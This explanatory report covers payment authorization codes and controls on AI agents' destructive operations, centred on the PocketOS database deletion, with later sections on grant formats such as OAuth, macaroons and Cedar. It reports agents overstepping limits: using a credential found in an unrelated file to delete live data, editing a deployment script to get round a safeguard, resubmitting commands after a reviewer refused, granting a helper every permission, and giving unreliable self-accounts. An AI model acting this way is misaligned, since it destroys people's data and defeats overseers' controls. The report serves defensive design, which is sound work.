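Here *k* is a secret key that only the device and the bank hold, and *n* is a counter that rises by one with each code. H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short value that nobody can predict without the key. The vertical bars join the items end to end. When the order arrives, the bank repeats the calculation with the account and amount it received. If malware has replaced the account or raised the amount to €5,200, the bank gets a different result and refuses the payment. The bank also stores the last counter value it accepted, so the same code cannot work twice.

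### What a code over amount and payee leaves open

Such a code protects only the details that go into it:

| What happens to the €4,200 payment | Does the code stop it? |
|---|---|
| Malware raises the amount to €5,200. | Yes |
| Malware replaces Alder's account with a thief's after approval. | Yes |
| Someone sends the approved order a second time. | Yes, because of the counter |
| Malware changes the payment reference from invoice 881 to another bill. | No |
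| Malware moves the payment date. | No |
| The supplier file already listed a thief's account under Alder's name. | No |
| The goods never arrived. | No |

The payment reference can matter as much as the account. If another customer of Alder owes €4,200 and replaces "invoice 881" with the number of his own bill, the code is valid and Alder receives the right amount. But Alder may credit the payment to the wrong customer, in which case the company still owes €4,200.

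A bank could extend the code to cover the reference and the date, but people would then have more to read or type for every payment. Software avoids this problem, so an enforcement point can bind an approval to every argument of an agent's proposed action, including the invoice number. It has to do this for actions other than payments, because an action such as deleting a database has no amount or payee.

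Tying the approval more tightly to the payment would still not solve the last two problems in the table. If the supplier file is wrong before anyone approves the payment, the code will protect the thief's account number from changes, just as it would have protected Alder's. Confirming that the goods arrived still requires a separate check, such as an attestation from the warehouse.

### Entering the details only once

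With "what you see is what you sign", customers type the payment details into the computer and then check them on the bank's device. Kiljan and colleagues propose "What You Enter Is What You Sign" to remove the checking step. The customer enters the account and the amount into the device, which displays a 16-character code. The customer then types this code into the computer, and the bank recovers the whole payment from it.

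In their case study, a Dutch account number takes 30 bits once the device has removed everything the bank can reconstruct, such as the country code. An amount of up to €999,999.99 takes 27 bits, and a check value computed with the secret key takes another 23. The total is 80 bits, which fits into a short code of 16 characters of five bits each.

In the worked example, the customer is paying €123,456.78 to account 759595879. Malware changes the account number to 307633357 but cannot compute a new check value without the key, so the bank discards the payment. An attacker could guess the check value, but there are 2^23 (about 8.4 million) possibilities. If the bank blocks further attempts after ten, the chance of success is roughly one in 840,000.

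One attack remains if the payee is dishonest and controls the customer's computer through malware. After the customer makes a genuine payment, the malware replaces the bank's confirmation with a message that the payment failed, so the customer enters the details again and pays a second time. The second code is valid because the customer produced it. Kiljan and colleagues suggest that banks watch for repeated payments to the same account within a short time.

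In a dispute, a valid code also does not prove to an outsider whether the bank or the device computed it, because both hold the same key. A digital signature would prove who signed, since only the signer holds the private key, but managing such keys is more complicated.

The case study presents a design without a user trial, so the claim that the design is easier to use is untested. The scheme also works only when the customer supplies the payment details. Kiljan and colleagues say that when an online shop supplies them, the older approach may still be better. The accounts-payable agent is like the shop because it proposes the account and amount, and a person only approves them. Having a clerk retype the details into a device would help only if the clerk took them from a reliable record, because a clerk who copied them from a forged invoice would send the bank an authenticated order to pay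 the thief.

### Whether people notice altered details

The older approach depends on people comparing what they see with what they intended. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with a simulated online bank that sent codes by text message. Participants played customers making payments, and in the attacked payments, the account number in the message differed from the one they intended to pay. According to Innovations Report's *Human error puts online banking security at risk*, the attack succeeded in 21% of cases when the researchers changed five or more digits, and in 61% when they changed only one.

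The 21% figure is more relevant to real theft, because a thief needs an account he can withdraw from, and its number is unlikely to differ from Alder's by only one digit. European account numbers also contain check digits, so changing a single digit makes the number invalid. But failing one time in five is still poor for a check on large payments.

People may also compare the message with the wrong thing. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the approval method they used with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and displayed the false details on the bank's confirmation page. Many participants checked their device against that page instead of the invoice, so the details matched and they didn't notice the change. Most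 participants did not verify their payments at all. People with a technical background or experience of several approval methods were less likely to fall for the attack.

Banks may encourage this mistake by showing the payment details on the confirmation page. Haupert and Gabert found that one German savings bank showed them there for codes sent by text message or app, but not for its card-reader method. A clerk who approves an agent's payments can make the same mistake by comparing the approval request with the agent's own summary. If a forged invoice has misled the agent, the request and the summary will match. The clerk needs to see the purchase order and the supplier's account details in records the agent cannot change.

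The exact percentages from 2008 should not be applied to today's banking apps. Participants then had to compare long numbers and copy a code, while a modern app may show the payee's name and ask for a fingerprint. A name is easier to recognise than an account number, but a fingerprint also makes it easier to approve without reading. The payer may also enter and approve a payment on the same phone, which weakens the assumption of a separate trusted display. Many people probably still approve payments without making the right comparison, since Haupert and Gabert observed this more than a decade later with people's usual approval methods. Software can do much of this comparison better than people. The payment service can check every digit of the account number against the approved supplier list, so a clerk can concentrate on whether a change to that list is genuine.

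### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The EBA and ECB report €4.2 billion of payment fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. This was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Credit transfers, which companies use to pay suppliers, accounted for €2.5 billion of the fraud, and cards for €1.3 billion.

Card payments made with strong authentication have lower fraud rates. In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the area was twice as high without it as with it. When the merchant's payment provider was outside the area, where the rules may not apply, the rate without strong authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

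For credit transfers, by contrast, fraud rates are higher among payments that had strong authentication. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the fact that banks tend to apply strong authentication to larger or riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts, are unattractive to thieves. This is plausible, but it also means that the card figures alone do not measure the effect of strong authentication. Some card fraud may have moved to payments without it, which would widen the gap in fraud rates without reducing total fraud by as much. Strong authentication also includes checking the customer's identity, so the figures do not isolate the effect of dynamic linking.

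Two exemptions from strong authentication are especially relevant to companies with an accounts-payable agent. The first lets businesses use secure corporate payment systems that offer equivalent protection. Fraud on these transfers was around 0.0001% by value, about a tenth of the rate for credit transfers overall. The second lets customers use strong authentication once to add a payee to a trusted list, then pay that payee without it. Fraud on these transfers was higher than on credit transfers overall, though still rare. An approved supplier list works in much the same way, so the check made when someone adds or changes an account has to protect every later payment to that account.

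Orders altered by fraudsters made up only 1% or 2% of credit transfer fraud by value in every half-year from 2022 to 2024. Dynamic linking is meant to stop this kind of attack, but the low share does not prove that it did, because the figures begin after the rule took effect and criminals may have found easier methods. The low share also does not contradict the laboratory studies, which measured how often people miss an attack, not how often criminals attempt one.

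Fraudsters now most often deceive the payer into making the transfer. This method's share of credit transfer fraud by value rose from 65% in 2023 to 74%, or about €1.85 billion, in 2024. In announcing the report, EBA (2025) said that strong authentication remains effective against the fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers will require new approaches. The two institutions also acknowledge that authenticating a payment does not automatically mean the customer authorized it in law. This matters to customers, who bore about 85% of credit transfer losses in 2024.

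"What you see is what you sign" cannot prevent fraud when the payment details are false from the start. Suppose a criminal posing as the supplier Alder tells the company about a new bank account and sends an invoice for €4,200. The clerk updates the supplier file, and the agent proposes the payment. The approval screen correctly shows the amount and the new account, and the clerk reads both carefully before approving. Nobody has altered the order, so the code matches it exactly.

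Verification of payee became mandatory for most banks in the euro area in October 2025, after the period these figures cover. It compares the name the payer enters with the name on the account, and the EBA and ECB expect that it may help contain fraud. A mismatch could warn the clerk that the new account does not belong to Alder, but the criminal may have an explanation ready, such as a new parent company. The clerk should therefore call Alder before changing the account, using a number already on file, not the one on the new invoice.

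## How do organisations control destructive and administrative operations?

A single command can delete a database containing years of records. Organisations therefore restrict which people and programs can reach a live system, require a second person for the most dangerous commands, and keep ways to undo the damage. Most of these controls were missing or incomplete when an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026.

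### The PocketOS deletion

Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and customers. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and PocketOS's founder, Crane, described it a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software. For that it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any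 operation. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume that held the production database, the live one customers relied on. The backups PocketOS knew about were on the same volume and were deleted too. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

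In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the same command as Crane and agrees that the token allowed more than the work required. They differ on whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway offered none. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project and environment, and says that this one had the widest setting because the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Those levels limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab does not say that they limit which operations it allows. A token for managing domains in the live environment might still be able to delete live data, so Crane's complaint partly stands.

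Reports also disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described a partial backup with significant gaps, and Techzine reported that data from recent months could not be fully recovered. Abdelwahab says that Railway later recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back, and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* also reports the recovery. Timing probably explains the difference, because Crane wrote when he had only the old backup. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on the dashboard. The claim that all the data came back is from Railway, which has an interest in making it, but the other reports of the recovery do not contradict it.

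### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. One security executive quoted by ITPro found this revealing, but Techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) advises readers to be skeptical of details the chatbot reported about itself.

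That caution is justified because a language model answers such a question by generating plausible text from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and the question about it. It has no reliable record of what caused its earlier output. The rule the agent quoted against itself prohibited destructive "git commands", which manage versions of source code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The confession also omits the location of the backups and the token's excessive permissions, without which the same guess would have done little harm. The request, the token's settings and anything the agent wrote before sending the request are better evidence, because the outcome could not have influenced them.

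### Two similar accidents

The Replit deletion of July 2025 is known mainly from the user's public account. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive responded to the incident. Replit's agent also apologised and was wrong about whether the data could be restored.

In July 2026, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the database structure of a personal web project. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command wipes and rebuilds a disposable "shadow" database, but the agent gave it the address of the live database instead. This reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely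 because the agent's outdated rebuilding instructions did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

The evidence for this case is thinner than for PocketOS. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) relies on one Reddit user's report, and the two other articles it lists appear to retell it. One of them dates the event to early August, although Antipov's article appeared on 30 July. The technical explanation is plausible, however, and the case is a useful contrast with PocketOS because this agent did not have to look for a credential. The developer had given it access to the live database.

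### Separate accounts and environments

An agent that can reach only a staging environment cannot delete live data, even if it guesses wrong. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a token on the same machine worked outside it. The separation therefore has to cover the files an agent can read as well as the system it is supposed to work on. A developer who runs an agent on a personal laptop may be giving it every password and token saved there.

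OpenAI found similar behaviour when it simulated how GPT-6 Astra would handle its employees' programming tasks. In one simulated task, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications. The model took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system, without asking. Monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials.

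The agent also needs its own account. Abdelwahab says Railway handled the PocketOS request exactly as it would have handled one from a developer's command line or an automated release system. If agents have separate accounts, a hosting company can refuse their deletions while still accepting an administrator's, and the log shows which account made each request. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted in ITPro, recommends giving each agent a separate account with the smallest necessary permissions.

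Railway now directs agents to a server built for them. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use, and the agent receives short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue", which is too strong because the fixed set of tools limits only requests made through that server. The PocketOS agent used a different route, with a token it had found on disk.

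### Just-in-time elevation

Some tasks require administrative rights. With just-in-time elevation, an account receives these rights only when it needs them, and only for a limited period. If Crane's domain token had expired fifteen minutes after he used it, the token would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

As with payments, the agent must not be able to approve its own requests. A time limit protects less against software than against people, since an agent that takes nine seconds per deletion can make 100 deletions in fifteen minutes. The temporary right should therefore specify the operation and its target as well as when it ends.

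This would have helped less in the Opus 5 case, because the developer wanted the agent to change the live database and would probably have approved it. It would have been better to let the agent prepare the changes on a copy and have someone else apply them.

### Separation of duty

That arrangement follows an old idea in bookkeeping. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, divide a purchase into four steps: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice and authorizing the payment. If a different person performs each step, the company's records should match reality unless some of those people conspire. Clark and Wilson apply the same idea to software, where a person who may write or certify a procedure for changing data may not run it, at least not on production data.

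Under that rule, an agent could write a database change, but a separate release process would test it on a copy and apply it to the live system. The agent would have no credential for applying the change. At PocketOS, by contrast, one agent decided to delete the volume, found the means to do it and carried out the deletion.

The second party can be another program, but a second copy of the same model is a poor choice because it may misread a situation in the same way. The agent also must not be able to change the reviewer's settings. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the Auto-review feature uses a second model to evaluate certain commands before they run outside the agent's restricted workspace. In a test that began just after Auto-review had refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs. Usually it submitted a similar command again, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited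 gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither.

### Dual authorization

Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve an operation before it can run. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lists it as AC-3(2) and lets each organisation decide which commands it covers. The catalogue suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder, and has a similar control for deleting backups. A valid token alone would not have been enough to delete a live volume if Railway had required two approvals.

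Approvals should go directly from the approvers to the enforcement point, because an agent may misjudge whether anyone has approved. OpenAI's system card summarises simulated cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model often tried to ask the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had already recognised that the messages were automated.

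How much a second approver adds depends on whether the two reviews are independent. Suppose each approver misses 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the second always copies the first, both miss 10%, and the second review adds only delay. In general, if the second approver copies the first on a share *c* of requests and reviews the rest independently, the share of bad requests that get through is

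0.10 × *c* + 0.01 × (1 − *c*).

| How often the second approver copies the first | Bad requests both approve |
|---|---|
| Never | 1% |
| On one request in five | 2.8% |
| On half of requests | 5.5% |
| Always | 10% |

An organisation can make approvers less likely to copy each other by hiding each one's decision until both have decided. But even approvers who never communicate can make the same mistake if they read the same misleading summary, such as one in which the agent calls a volume that is still in use "unused staging storage". It would be better for one approver to check why the deletion is needed while the other checks records the agent cannot edit to see which services use the volume.

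Two approvers also refuse more good requests than one. If each wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, and their mistakes are independent, nearly 10% are refused (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). That is acceptable for deleting a production database but hardly acceptable for restarting a test server, so organisations should reserve dual authorization for a short list of commands.

### Emergency access with later review

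Some emergencies leave no time for two approvals. If an attacker is copying customer records at 3 a.m., an administrator has to shut off access immediately. NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization when protecting public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, lets one person act first and justify it afterwards. The organisation keeps a powerful account that nobody uses for ordinary work. Logging in to it immediately alerts other staff, and the rights expire after a short time. The system records every command, and someone else reviews the record the next day. The account should not depend on the usual login service, because the emergency may be a failure of that service.

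Reviewing actions afterwards works well when people can reverse them, such as disabling an account or stopping a service. It is much less useful for permanent deletion, because a reviewer who finds a mistake cannot restore the data. Emergency rights should therefore rarely include deleting backups or shortening a deletion delay.

An agent should not be able to declare an emergency or authorise itself to use the emergency procedure. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main version of the code, so the model edited the deployment script to add an exception and then tried to use it. The user's request doesn't establish that the user was entitled to waive the safeguard. A proper emergency procedure would have checked this and left the safeguard in place for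 the next deployment.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed or soft deletion marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period, during which someone can restore it. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through the dashboard 48 hours to restore it, but deletions through the API took effect at once. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation also applies here, because a safeguard on one route gives little protection if another route lacks it.

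The delay before a deletion becomes final must be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. PocketOS's database disappeared on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. The company noticed quickly because its service broke, but a small firm might not miss an archive until Monday. The system should therefore notify the owner immediately. The credential that requests a deletion should not also be able to make it final.

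Delaying the deletion of volumes does not protect against every kind of loss. In the Opus 5 case, the tables were wiped but the database continued to exist, so such a delay would not have applied. Recovering from that kind of accident requires a backup or a database that can be restored to an earlier point in time. The command's name also made it easy to mistake for a harmless comparison, and a filter that looked only for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have allowed it. Antipov recommends confirmation before every "prisma migrate" command, a preview of the changes, and read-only access by default.

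### Isolated backups

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent cannot destroy it along with the original. It should be in a different account, preferably at another site, and the agent's credentials should not permit deleting or overwriting it. Railway intended its off-site backups for hardware failures and natural disasters, but the PocketOS token also gave no access to them.

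How much data a company can lose depends on the age of its last usable backup. With daily backups, PocketOS would have had to reconstruct at most about a day of bookings instead of three months. A company also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to discover a problem. If an agent slowly corrupts records for six weeks and the oldest backup is thirty days old, every backup contains some of the damage.

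Restoring data does not undo what happened in the meantime. After PocketOS went back to its old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, the payment company, was still billing them. Crane expected sorting out the difference to take weeks. The later recovery probably made this easier, but it came after the confusion at rental counters on Saturday morning.

### Requests at machine speed

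Administrators designed many of these controls for people, who type one command at a time and may notice a problem after the first. An agent can do far more damage before anyone reacts. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a developer's files at that rate, about 466 a second. Even if the exact figures are wrong, nobody could have followed the deletions on a screen and stopped them in time.

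A limit on the rate of deletions can restore some of that time. At 100 files a minute, deleting 48,000 would take eight hours. But limiting the number of requests would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request removed everything. The enforcement point has to check how much an operation would destroy, for example by allowing the deletion of one temporary file but holding the deletion of any volume attached to a live service.

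Agents can also keep resubmitting a refused request when a person would stop out of fatigue or embarrassment. If a pair of approvers lets through 1% of bad requests and an agent submits 50 differently worded versions of the same one, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, assuming the decisions are independent. The system should link repeated requests for the same target and suspend the agent after a few refusals.

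Typing an instruction is also an unreliable way to stop an agent. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a bug in a mode that was supposed to restrict what the agent could do. An operator should be able to stop an agent by revoking its credentials and ending its running processes.

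Abdelwahab argues that people stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, whereas agents tend to continue. In the Opus 5 case, however, the agent stopped after a few minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. This helped start the recovery, but the tables were already gone.

### How often models avoid destructive actions

Developers have begun to measure whether models avoid destructive actions without being told to, and the results have improved quickly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's tests of destructive behaviour in production environments. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 (the model that deleted PocketOS's database) in 8.2%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 0.8%.

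OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, though every task had a safe solution. OpenAI's confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and weakened security in 8.1%, while GPT-6 Astra did neither. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates fell to 0.0% and 1.9% respectively. Written instructions can therefore greatly reduce these actions, even though they cannot enforce compliance.

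The improvement is less complete in situations like the start of the PocketOS accident, when the agent hit an obstacle and looked for a way around it. OpenAI gave models mostly low-stakes tasks in which they hit barriers such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

Anthropic ran a comparable test, Siren, on six Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused off-limits resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series did so in between 0.6% and 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to leave the permitted environment. The models ran without the protections of Anthropic's released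 products, so the rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour.

Better model behaviour reduces the number of destructive actions that other controls have to catch. Suppose agents face 10,000 situations in which a destructive shortcut is available, and approvers catch 99% of attempts to take it. A model that tries the shortcut 8.2% of the time makes 820 attempts, of which about eight succeed. At 0.8%, it makes 80 attempts, of which about one succeeds. Without approvers, however, all 80 would succeed.

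Rare failures still matter when agents do a lot of work. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's examples of this category include deleting cloud data without approval, among other behaviour. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks, a company whose agents performed 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six flags a day. Another model assigned the flags, and OpenAI warns that behaviour on its internal tasks may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

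These tests also measure mainly what a model does on its own initiative. An attacker may use indirect prompt injection to get a well-behaved model to delete something. The security company Gray Swan tested such attacks for data destruction and other harms. Attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A good result for one model also does not automatically apply to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goals. It adds that analyses of Mythos 5's internal workings indicate the model was aware of overstepping. Exame notes that Anthropic's own documentation for managed agents says model behaviour is not a security control.

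### Delay, lockout and over-granting

All of these controls slow ordinary work. If a company's staff and agents make 40 elevation requests a day and wait 20 minutes for each, the waits total more than 13 hours a day. When an agent has to wait, so does the person who needs its result. Delaying deletion also means paying to store unwanted data, and it can conflict with a customer's legal right to have personal data erased promptly.

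Approvers may also be unavailable. If two named approvers are each reachable within fifteen minutes 80% of the time, and their availability is independent, both are reachable only 64% of the time. Letting any two members of a group of five approve raises this to about 99% under the same assumptions. But availability isn't independent if all five live in the same time zone, where they may all be asleep at 3 a.m., so the company still needs an emergency procedure.

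People respond to delay by asking for more access than they need, and administrators often grant it to avoid the next request. Abdelwahab attributes the broad token at PocketOS to "the path of least resistance". Agents can also give other agents more access than they need. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge finished code. The model enabled every available action across the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled the helper to run.

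Companies can find some excess rights by comparing the rights each account holds with those it has used over the past few months. An administrator should check with the account's owner before removing the unused ones, because some rights are needed only once a year, for example for year-end accounting. Removing an unused right from an agent usually causes little disruption if the agent can request it again through just-in-time elevation.

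## How is the scope of an agent's authority written down?

To remove an agent's unused rights, an administrator needs a precise record of the rights it has. Suppose that on Monday the finance director replaces the accounts-payable agent's quarterly grant with a tighter one. Until Friday, the agent may pay suppliers on the approved list, into their recorded accounts, up to €5,000 a payment and €20,000 a week. It may not pass this authority to another agent. People can read such a grant as prose, but an enforcement point needs each limit in a separate field to compare with a proposed action.

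### The fields of a grant

| Field | In the director's grant | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor and holder | From the finance director to the accounts-payable agent | Any program that obtains the grant can use it, and nobody knows who is answerable. |
| Operation | Paying | The agent may also be able to add payees or raise its own limit. |
| Target | Suppliers on the approved list | The agent can pay a stranger. |
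| Arguments | The supplier's recorded account | A forged invoice can send Alder's money to a thief. |
| Amount | €5,000 a payment | A lost decimal point turns €4,200.00 into €420,000. |
| Cumulative limit | €20,000 a week | Many ordinary payments can add up to a large loss. |
| Number of uses | Not stated | The agent can pay the same invoice twice. |
| Duration | Until Friday | The grant still works after everyone has forgotten it. |
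| Onward delegation | None | The agent can give the same right to a helper the director has never heard of. |

The holder's identity matters because one agent's grant may cover a €4,200 payment that another's does not. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which sets out authorization rules for agents, requires every action to be checked against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited at the time of the request. It also treats delegation as a contract that includes the purpose of the work.

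The director's grant does not limit the number of uses, so the agent could pay invoice 881 twice, or settle a €5,400 invoice with two payments of €2,700. Requiring an invoice number and allowing one payment per number would prevent both, provided the number came from purchase records that neither the agent nor the supplier can edit.

Some words in the grant also need exact meanings. The "recorded" account could be the one on file when the director issued the grant or the one on file at the time of payment. Under the first reading, the agent can't pay an account that was changed fraudulently after the grant was issued, but it also can't pay one that was changed legitimately until the director issues a new grant. "A week" could mean a calendar week or any seven days. Under a longer grant that used calendar weeks, the agent could pay €20,000 on Sunday and another €20,000 on Monday.

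### Why the fifth payment needs memory

Suppose a "recorded" account is one that was on file when the director issued the grant. If the agent proposes paying Alder €4,200 on Tuesday, the enforcement point allows it. It refuses a payment of €5,400 because the limit is €5,000, but the agent can refer that invoice to the director. It also refuses to send €4,200 to a changed account, even if the invoice gives a convincing reason for the change.

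By Thursday the agent has made four payments of €4,200, a total of €16,800, and proposes a fifth. The enforcement point should refuse because the total would reach €21,000. But the fifth proposal may have the same supplier, account and amount as one it allowed earlier. A check that looks only at the current call cannot distinguish them. The enforcement point has to remember *s*, the sum already paid or reserved that week, and allow a payment of *a* only if

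*a* ≤ 5,000 and *s* + *a* ≤ 20,000.

With *s* at 16,800, it could still allow a payment of €3,200. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) makes a similar distinction between contracts on a single step and contracts on the whole record of a run.

The check and the update of *s* must also happen in a single step. If the agent has paid €16,000 and two requests for €3,000 arrive at once, both checks may read €16,000 and allow the payments, bringing the total to €22,000.

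### Four ways to express the same grant

With OAuth scopes, the company would give the agent a token labelled something like "payments.write". The label specifies the operation, and the token's expiry time sets how long the authority lasts. The payment service has to enforce the other limits in its own code. It could define finer labels, but a separate label for every combination of supplier, account and amount would soon become unmanageable. This weakness affects many agents, because the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth as its primary method of authorizing them, as *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes.

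OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension known as RFC 9396, replaces the label with structured data. The director's grant could look like this:

```
{ "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "payees": "approved_suppliers",
  "account": "as_recorded",
  "max_per_payment_eur": 5000,
  "max_per_week_eur": 20000,
  "valid_until": "2026-11-20T17:00:00Z",
  "may_delegate": false }
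```

The standard requires only the "type" field and defines a few common ones, such as "actions". The payment service has to define and enforce the rest. The weekly maximum has no effect unless the service adds up the payments.

Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, are tokens that carry a list of conditions called caveats. A company could give its agent a macaroon with caveats such as "operation = pay", "amount ≤ 5000" and "time < Friday 17:00". The payment service accepts the token only if every caveat holds. The service must be programmed to check each caveat, and it must keep a running total to enforce a weekly spending limit.

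Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, keeps the rules at the enforcement point instead of in a token. With amounts in whole euros, the grant could be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts-payable",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource in SupplierList::"approved"
) when {
  context.account == resource.recordedAccount &&
  context.amount <= 5000 &&
  context.paidThisWeek + context.amount <= 20000 &&
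  context.now < datetime("2026-11-20T17:00:00Z")
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule. It evaluates each request separately, so the application must supply "paidThisWeek". If the application fails to update that figure, Cedar allows the fifth payment even though the policy is correct. A company can combine these methods, for example by using an OAuth token to identify the agent and a Cedar policy to decide on the payment.

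### Giving a helper less authority

Suppose a different grant did allow delegation, and the accounts-payable agent wanted a helper to pay only Alder, up to €1,000 at a time. With a macaroon, the agent can add these two caveats itself. A macaroon's signature is a chain of keyed hashes, similar to the codes that banks compute over payments:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier), *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, first caveat), *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, second caveat), and so on.

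Only the payment service holds the key *k*. The agent receives the caveats and the last signature, which it can use to add another caveat and so narrow the token further. It cannot widen the token by removing a caveat, because that would require an earlier signature, which it cannot compute from a later one.

With OAuth, the agent must request a second token from the authorization server. If the token contains structured details, the server needs its own rule for deciding whether the new request is narrower, because RFC 9396 has no general way to compare two sets of details. With Cedar, the company can write a policy for the helper and require both policies to permit each payment.

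*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the narrowing rule to agents and ties each token to a purpose. In tests, it stopped all ten violations that a fixed list of allowed tools let through, and the agents still completed all their tasks. The paper also proves where narrowing alone is enough and where a system also needs controls on content.

Narrowing a token does not by itself limit what several helpers can do together. If the agent gives two helpers copies of a token with a €20,000 weekly limit, together they could pay €40,000 a week unless the payment service counts both against one total. The agent can divide the limit between them, but then one helper may run out while the other has money left.

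A ban on onward delegation is also hard to enforce with a token that works for anyone who holds it, because the agent can give a copy to a helper. The payment service can address this by requiring whoever presents the token to prove they hold a particular cryptographic key. The agent could still make payments itself at a helper's request, because the ban only limits who can use the grant.

### What Agenra remembers and proves

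*Agenra* keeps the memory that a limit on several payments needs. Each permission has a quota, and the monitor, its enforcement point, counts every use. An action must be within two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, and each list has its own counters. In its notation, a permission for two suppliers could be:

```
payment.send(@alder, @birch) {
  args: [account, amount]
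  quota: 4
  where: { amount: range(0, 5000) } }
```

The name "@alder" stands for an account that can come only from a designated lookup in the supplier file. If a later lookup returns a different account, the monitor stops accepting "@alder" for the rest of the task. This would catch a change made after the first lookup, but not one made before it.

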